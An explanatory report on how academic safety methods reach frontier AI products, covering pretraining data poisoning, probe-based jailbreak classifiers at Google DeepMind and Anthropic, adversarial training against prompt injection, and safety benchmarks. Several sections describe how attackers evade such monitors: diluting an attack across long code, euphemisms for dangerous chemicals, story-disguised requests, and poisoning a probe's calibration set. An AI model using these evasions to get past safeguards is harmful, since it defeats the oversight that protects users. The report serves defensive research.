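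According to the paper's list of contributions, Javier Rando designed and ran these pretraining experiments with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones, all three at Anthropic. Rando and Carlini had worked on Zhang's study before joining the company.

The central hypothesis, that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, came from experiments by Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute and Oxford. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute designed and ran most of the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments. The Pythia work used Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, and the team also had access to Isambard-AI, a national system run by the University of Bristol.

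A university group could therefore have proposed the hypothesis and tested it on an existing open model. It might also have managed the larger runs with enough time on a national supercomputer. Anthropic's main contribution was to train many models from scratch while increasing the amount of data with model size, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. The largest further test would be a frontier model's own pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in such runs and check whether they survive, which only the developers can do.

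## What must labs add before an academic method can run in a product?

A lab has to reduce the computation the method needs so that it can run on every request, and build the software to run it. The lab also has to train the method on data that resembles what users send and tune it so that it rarely blocks harmless requests. After that, the lab has to keep testing it with attacks and readjust it whenever the underlying model changes.

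Linear probes began as a university research tool, and in January 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described in detail how they had turned these probes into safeguards.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe converts a model's activations into a single score:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is a list of activations, **w** is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), converts the score into a probability. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe has weights (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. A prompt that produces activations (2, −1) gets a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.82. The system flags the prompt if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

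To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model and record the activations. They then adjust **w** and *b* to minimize the cross-entropy between the probe's probabilities and the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

Alain and Bengio, of Mila and the University of Montreal, introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99 percent of images, while a probe on the last layer tested misclassified 31 percent. Later layers add no information about the image, but they put the existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

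A measuring instrument like this only has to be informative. A safeguard has to decide what to do about every request.

### Why probes missed attacks in long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose this subject partly because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary questions about programming and computer security. Their probes used activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

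The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, and the standard designs failed on long ones. A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0, and the 50 tokens of an attack each score 5 while all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2, so the probe flags the attack. If an attacker puts the same 50 tokens into 900,000 tokens of computer code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the attack. This length is realistic, since the harmless long prompts in DeepMind's tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

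Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution. But a 900,000-token prompt then has 900,000 chances to trigger a false alarm.

The probe that DeepMind selected for further study is a compromise that slides a 10-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average of the scores in each window, and uses the highest average. In the example, any window entirely within the attack has an average of 5, however long the rest of the prompt is. An attention probe supplies the weights by learning which tokens matter most. DeepMind combined attention probes with the sliding window, both of which earlier papers had introduced.

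The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that performed about as well as the selected probe.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
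| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-score probe (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine kinds of test prompt, including short and multi-turn conversations. DeepMind weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and it wanted to avoid disturbing other users.

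Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A better design achieved nearly the same result without the extra cost.

The selected probe still missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Its training data contained only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across the situations that arise in a product.

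### Pairing a probe with a language model

In the paper's main results table, the best probes beat the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used as a classifier and come close to Flash and Pro. They also cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. In places the paper goes further than this table supports, claiming that its best probes outperform language models used as classifiers.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked best. DeepMind set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Flash to classify. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and it used Flash on fewer than 10 percent of prompts. The error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

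Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, so probes at Google count as "running in a deployed product." They don't specify which design Google deployed or what happens when a probe flags a request.

### How Anthropic combined probes and classifiers

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers were expensive to run. They also checked inputs and outputs separately, which attackers could exploit by scattering a forbidden question through a long piece of code, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked harmless by itself.

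In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but increased the safeguard's compute use by 50%. To run the exchange classifier less often, the researchers eventually put a linear probe in front of it.

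Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer and, like the original output classifier, gives a new score after each token. Two changes to its training improved the probe's performance.

The first was logit smoothing, which averages the scores of the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is about −0.3, so an isolated spike doesn't trigger an alarm.

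The other was a weighted loss. The training data has one label for each exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving that opening a low score. Anthropic instead minimizes

Σ *w*ₜ × (cross-entropy between the label and σ(*z*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*)

and *z*ₜ is the smoothed score at token *t*. If three successive scores in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The harmless opening barely affects the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, which is the error that would interrupt a user.

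Each change reduced the success rate of recorded jailbreaks, and using both reduced it further. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's.

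| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the strongest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7 percent for the original system.

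The evidence that it resists jailbreaks better is less conclusive. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak, meaning one that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in enough detail. No jailbreak worked on all eight. At the two-classifier system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so the lower count could easily be luck.

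Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The 0.38 percent figure comes from its 2025 study of the original system. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073 percent for their own version of that system, and from that baseline the fall is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The 0.05 percent figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system ran on real requests but its decisions did not affect users. The paper also describes the system as guarding that model, so probes count as "running in a deployed product" at Anthropic too.

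### What a probe costs to run

Each weight in a probe requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A probe on all layers therefore takes about

2 × (number of layers) × (activations per layer)

operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues applied this to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, and got about 377,000. They assumed 46 layers of 4,096 activations, but Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, lists 62 layers of 5,376. The corrected figure is

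2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000.

The model's forward pass, the calculation that processes one token, takes about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion in total. The probe adds roughly 1/81,000 of that, compared with about 1/143,000 using the original figure, so the correction makes no practical difference.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, or 15 percent of the main model's computation. If a probe sent it 5.5 percent of the traffic, the average across all traffic would fall to 440 million operations per token, or about 0.8 percent. The classifier would still account for nearly all of the added computation, so a lab would save more by sending it fewer exchanges than by simplifying the probe.

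Suppose the model handles 10 million requests a day in a product, at 1,000 tokens each. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second could do a day's arithmetic for the probe in about 17 seconds. The main model would need nearly 16 such chips running all day.

### How many harmless requests get blocked

Computing cost is only one of the constraints. If nearly all of those 10 million requests are harmless and the safeguard has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it blocks

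10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 harmless requests a day.

DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. If Google used it without a second check on 10 million such prompts a day, it would block 70,000 of them. If there were also 100 real attacks that day and the probe caught 90, fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests would be an attack.

Academic papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples, but it does not determine where to set the threshold.

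A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the required false-positive rate. If five of the 1,000 harmless prompts in a test score higher than every attack, and the other 995 score lower than every attack, the AUROC is 0.995. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags those five prompts, so the false-positive rate is at least 0.5 percent. If the product allows a rate of only 0.1 percent, the probe can't catch any of the attacks.

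Real monitors have a milder version of this problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested probes on several benchmarks, including some for AI agents. On two of them, the probes had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but caught only 64 and 72 percent of cases at a threshold meant to give a 5 percent false alarm rate. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would produce 500,000 false alarms daily. On another benchmark, thresholds meant to give a 10 percent false alarm rate gave 18.7 to 20.0 percent.

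Test sets may also be too small to measure low error rates. If a probe flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, which would block 30,000 of every 10 million harmless requests a day. False alarms are more likely in agent tasks because one task can involve many checks. If each of 50 steps has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 4.9 percent of harmless tasks would trigger at least one.

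An academic score can be a poor guide to how a method will perform in a product. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 public datasets, where the test examples resembled the training examples, and the attention probe was among the best. In the Gemini tests, the same design missed 88 percent of long attacks.

### Six engineering additions

These are the additions that turned probes into product safeguards:

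- Approximation. Anthropic averages the last 16 scores during training, but in use it substitutes a running average that stores only one number between tokens. DeepMind worked out how to update an attention probe after each token without going back over the whole prompt. EK-FAC and query batching similarly made influence functions affordable.
- Infrastructure. At two bytes per number, the activations from all layers of Gemma 3 27B take up about 0.67 megabytes per token, so 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens would fill 6.7 terabytes. Anthropic, which uses every layer, recomputes activations during training, while DeepMind uses one layer and saves them to disk. Anthropic also found that software bugs could create jailbreaks even when the classifiers themselves worked.
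- Proprietary data. DeepMind used attacks labelled by security experts and real traffic from Google products, with personal information removed. Anthropic tested its probes on about 7,000 exchanges from its own red-teamers. Outsiders can improve training data too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added harmless near-copies of attacks and other look-alikes to a probe's training data. This cut the share of near-copies flagged from 80 to 17 percent, and the share of look-alikes from 98 to 11 percent.
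- Calibration on real traffic. Anthropic set its thresholds to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the previous-generation system refused 0.073 percent and the exchange classifier 0.038 percent. The error happened to favor users, but the company could discover it only by measuring live traffic.
- Adaptive red teaming. DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories. The selected probe missed 42 percent of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which weakens Anthropic's argument that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output. Anthropic's bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for its two-classifier system, but experts working outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.
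- Maintenance. A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so a lab has to check it again whenever that model changes.

Labs can easily miss the need for maintenance because a model update can leave the AUROC almost unchanged. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, an attack scores 6, and the system flags anything that scores at least 4. If an update adds 2 to every score, the attack still ranks highest, but the system now flags two of the three harmless prompts.

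In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) of Kookmin University in Seoul used public models to measure how model updates affect guardrail probes. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then switched to an updated model without adjusting the probe. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, although no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. On 10 million harmless requests a day, that update would raise the number blocked from about 100,000 to 1.5 million.

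Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts is a simple repair, and it brought the false-positive rate back to its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it. But attackers can then target the stored set. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1 percent target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, this raised the threshold so far that the probes caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful requests. A lab that recalibrates its probes this way has to protect a few hundred or thousand stored prompts as carefully as its training data.

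## Which academic safety methods did not carry over to frontier language models?

Randomized smoothing, which guarantees that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer, has barely reached frontier language models. The same is true of formal models for machines that learn what people want or limit their own side effects. Adversarial training and early jailbreak defenses have had more use. Google DeepMind tested several of these defenses on Gemini and used a reworked form of adversarial training to develop Gemini 2.5.

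### Randomized smoothing

Researchers proposed many defenses against the small changes that fool image classifiers, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a defense guaranteed to withstand changes up to a certain size.

Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

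*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common label and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.9 and *p*_B is 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For scale, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Software estimates the two probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of error.

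On ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, the smoothed classifier gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49 percent of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12 percent at a radius of 3. No other method with a guarantee worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

Smoothing is hard to apply to language models because its guarantee depends on a measure of distance between inputs. A word cannot be changed by 0.03, and an attacker who can paste in a whole paragraph has no reason to keep the change small. The method also needs a fixed list of answers to vote on. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that most work on smoothing assumes a model that outputs class probabilities, whereas 100 noisy runs of a chatbot could produce 100 differently worded replies. Model size is a lesser obstacle, because the proof assumes nothing about the network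 being smoothed.

A safeguard classifier, which only has to label text as harmful or harmless, would avoid the voting problem but not the distance problem. Running it on 100 noisy copies of the text would also take about 100 times as much compute. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues describe formal worst-case guarantees as still "limited to only small models in toy settings."

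### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has no such guarantee, but for years it was the strongest practical defense for image classifiers. It trains the model on attacks against itself by solving

minimize over θ: the average of max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*, θ), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes adversarial training as two steps. The inner step searches for the change to an image that most increases the model's loss, measured against the correct label. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

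Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel image "cat" if 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 0.6 is positive. The image (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.1, so it is labeled "cat." An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 chooses (0.47, 0.43), which lowers the score to −0.05 and changes the label. Adversarial training adds this altered image to the training data, labeled "cat." *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that larger networks and stronger attacks during training both improved resistance to attacks transferred from other models.

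Adversarial training assumes that attacks are small and take little computation to find. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) explained in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* why neither assumption holds for text. People don't inspect a chatbot's input for subtle changes, so the only real limit on an attack is how much text the model can read. An image attack may need one to five gradient computations, while GCG, the automated jailbreak search, takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks in computer vision, which is too much for developers to run it at every training step.

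Researchers from the University of Maryland and New York University fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions mixed with jailbreaks written by people, which it was taught to refuse. They used human-written jailbreaks because generating attacks automatically takes much more compute. GCG, an automated attack, still succeeded 95 or 96 percent of the time, about the same as before the training. When they also penalized the harmful answers directly, the model responded to most instructions by repeating words such as "cannot".

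Shi and colleagues got much better results at Google DeepMind. They wanted to stop prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email. Their training data took three steps to build:

1. They wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to private information.
2. Automated attackers found injections that made the model leak this information, and another program used them to generate thousands more.
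3. For each successful attack, the team generated a response in which the model ignored the injection and finished the user's task.

The table shows how often new attacks, optimized separately against each model, stole a passport number. Beam Search, like GCG, produces strings of odd tokens, while TAP and Actor Critic produce natural language.

| Attack | Through email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Through a calendar event, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
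|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points. The calendar results suggest that some of the resistance extends to tools absent from the training data, but TAP still nearly always succeeded in the calendar tests. A common objection to adversarial training had been that it reduces general ability, but Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss.

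The team kept the central idea of adversarial training, which is to train a model on attacks that beat it. They dropped the limit on how much an attack could change the input, and they produced the attacks in bulk instead of at every training step. In this form, adversarial training counts as "running in a deployed product."

### Perplexity filters and reworded prompts

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can flag them by their high perplexity, meaning that a language model finds the text hard to predict. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request in a standard test set without a suffix. The filter then caught essentially every GCG attack on five small models.

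The filter also flagged about 6 percent of ordinary instructions. A version that checked the prompt in short windows flagged about 9 percent, so it would block about 900,000 of every 10 million harmless requests a day. The researchers called such a rate untenable for a filter used alone and suggested sending suspicious prompts to further checks.

They also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. This cut the GCG attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 5 percent, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 15 percent, depending on the model. Another defense randomly split tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing," to disrupt suffixes that rely on exact tokens. It reduced the success rate on Vicuna only to 52 percent. It also raised the share of harmful requests without a suffix that Vicuna answered from 6 to 11 percent, apparently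 because the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenized text.

Jain and colleagues then attacked their own defenses. They had trouble using GCG to find suffixes that were both effective and easy to predict, so they thought filters might work better for text than they had for images. They warned that this depended on the weakness of text optimizers at the time.

But attackers can avoid the filter by writing in ordinary language, without a better optimizer. Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless text. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even though they had optimized it against a version of Gemini without the filter.

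Their results for paraphrasing were less consistent. Paraphrasing reduced successful attacks on Gemini 1.5 almost to zero without hurting summaries of harmless emails, but it helped only slightly on Gemini 2.0. It also adds a delay, since the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready.

The same tests included spotlighting, a method related to random token splitting. It inserts a special marker every eight characters into text from an untrusted source and tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. The team found that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. They expected it to do worse in languages such as Chinese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word.

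*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections also fail when attackers adapt to them.

### Learning goals and limiting side effects

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning addresses a different risk, that a machine will pursue the wrong goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions.

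Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. People who want tea fill the kettle 90 percent of the time, and people who want coffee fill it 30 percent of the time. When the owner fills the kettle, the probability of tea rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the right drink earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 2, making tea immediately is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 points on average. Asking first loses 0.1 points but leads to the right drink, so it is worth 0.9 and the robot asks. This appeals to safety researchers because a machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to consult people.

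In the original solution to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the planner has to consider every rule that the human might use to choose an action for each possible goal. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals, so 5 actions and 10 goals give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. It also relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the best strategy was for the human to teach and for the robot to interpret the human's actions as lessons.

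Faster planning doesn't help a developer who can't specify the task as an assistance game. That requires a set of possible goals, fixed throughout the interaction, and a description of how actions change the world. A designer can supply these for a simulated kitchen, but not for an assistant that drafts contracts and debugs software. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, which labs use, also infers a reward from people's choices. But it typically produces a single reward model before the assistant is trained, so the assistant doesn't explicitly weigh competing guesses about what its user wants.

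Impact penalties have a similar problem. They subtract points for changes that an agent makes to its surroundings:

score = task reward − λ × (amount of change)

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for crossing a room, loses 1 for each step, and loses λ for each object it changes. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, so it scores 6 − λ. The safe route takes 6 steps and scores 4. Any λ above 2 makes the safe route score higher, even if the designer never thought about vases. Software can count such changes in a small simulated world. But an assistant that edits a company's code is supposed to change things, and a simple count can't separate the changes its user wants from the damage.

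### Which methods did labs actually try?

No lab is known to have trained a frontier model with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or an impact penalty. It would be too strong to say that these methods failed, because nobody has tested them on a frontier model.

| Method | Assumption that broke down | Known use on frontier language models |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Inputs have a useful measure of distance, and answers come from a fixed list | None |
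| Adversarial training against small changes | Attacks are small and cheap to find | Reworked for Gemini 2.5 |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks look unnatural | Tested on Gemini |
| Paraphrasing | Attacks stop working when reworded | Tested on Gemini |
| Random token splitting | Attacks depend on exact tokens | Tested on Gemini in a related form (spotlighting) |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Designers can list the possible goals and model the world | None |
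| Impact penalties | Designers can measure unwanted change | None |

Google DeepMind tested filters and paraphrasing on Gemini, but the tests don't establish whether it deployed or dropped them. The table contains no documented case of a lab adopting a method and then abandoning it. Anthropic came closer to explaining a rejection when it cited the limits of unlearning as a reason to filter pretraining data instead.

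Researchers can also dismiss a method too early. Basu and colleagues called influence functions fragile three years before Anthropic scaled them up, using an approximation that needed less compute and making a narrower claim about what the scores mean. Adversarial training needed similar changes. Randomized smoothing may be harder to adapt, because its guarantee is the main reason to use it, and a version for text would need a new definition of which inputs count as close.

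### Safety scores that rise with capability

A method can also get credit when it made no difference. If a lab adopts an academic technique and its next model gets a better safety score, the score may have improved only because the model is more capable.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem was. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then adjusted every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated each one's rank correlation with the capability score.

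| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting optimized jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting known prompting tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
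| WMDP biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The researchers argued that companies could use such scores for "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary progress as safety progress. The same split appeared in image models, where scores on naturally difficult photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to gradient-based attacks had a correlation of −0.42. Making models larger was therefore unlikely to solve the problem that adversarial training addressed.

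These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, and results from later studies are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency toward unsafe behavior, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-using agents were generally safer, but capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

The scoring rule can also change the answer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of safe records that models correctly recognized had a correlation of 0.16 with general knowledge. For average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. R-Judge's official score had a worse flaw. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers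 "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives it a score of

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Different safety benchmarks may measure different abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate abilities. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to the ability that TruthfulQA measures, so a method that improves one may not improve the other.

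Testing the same model with and without a safety method is the best way to avoid crediting the method for the effects of a more capable model. Li and colleagues did this for unlearning, and Anthropic did it for Constitutional Classifiers. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 is harder to interpret because the newer model was also more capable. Shi and colleagues had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspected that this was why the success rate of natural-language attacks fell less. If they are right, the comparison understates the benefit of adversarial training. Only Google could settle the question, because it would require training a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the attack data and testing it.

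## What do publication records and the labs' own requests show about what labs take from universities?

The individual methods covered so far may be unusual, since methods that interest a lab are the easiest to trace. Publication records and labs' requests for research cover much more of the field. The records show that companies and universities publish on many of the same topics, but company papers get far more citations. The requests show that labs want help with some problems that very few conference papers address. Neither source often reveals whether a lab used a particular piece of academic work.

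### What three labs published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The three researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, included papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author employed by the company. They assigned each paper to a single topic.

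About 39 percent of the papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 24 percent were about interpretability, the effort to explain a model's internal workings in terms people can understand. Only two were about unlearning. None were about the risks of several AI systems interacting or about AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. Academics and nonprofits were already exploring both topics.

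Delaney and colleagues thought commercial incentives explained some of this pattern. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, so a company has two reasons to pay for it. Research on multi-agent risks has less commercial value, so they expected it to progress slowly without outside support.

The rules for selecting papers affect what counts as company research. They would normally exclude Zou and colleagues' jailbreak paper, because its first author was at Carnegie Mellon, but would include Anthropic's influence function study, even though it had university contributors.

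The count also misses unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues thought companies were especially likely to keep robustness research private, because publishing a defense can help attackers defeat it. The ten robustness papers they found may therefore understate how much robustness research the labs were doing.

### Who gets cited

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared generative AI research at five companies and six American universities, using 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of these papers as safety and reliability research, of which 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

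Strauss and colleagues then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. The table gives the results for all generative AI research, not just safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
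| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

A few famous papers can dominate these totals. The researchers noticed that their data lacked the citations to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 13,000 in all, which would have raised OpenAI's total by 73 percent.

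Citations are also a poor measure of whether a lab uses a method. For example, xAI and Meta use the WMDP paper's benchmark but apparently not its unlearning method, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between the two. A lab can also cite research when rejecting a method, as Anthropic did when it cited work on the weaknesses of unlearning.

Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their data, although these are often the best public evidence that a lab has used a method. They also found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which is the work safeguard classifiers do. Publication counts therefore make these classifiers seem unimportant, even though they are among the few methods known to run in deployed products.

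Joint papers might be better evidence of exchange between companies and universities, but they are uncommon. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) calculates the ratio of AI preprints with both academic and industry authors to the number expected if authors teamed up at random. If half of all authors worked in universities and half in industry, random pairing would make 50 percent of two-author papers mixed, and a ratio of 0.3 would mean that only 15 percent were. The ratio was typically between 0.23 and 0.37, and it rose to between 0.33 and 0.47 after the researchers reassigned authors whose employers had been unknown.

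People mostly write papers with their colleagues, so random pairing is an unrealistic baseline for co-authorship. Still, the main papers on optimized jailbreaks, goal misgeneralization and near-constant data poisoning are unusual in having authors both inside and outside the companies.

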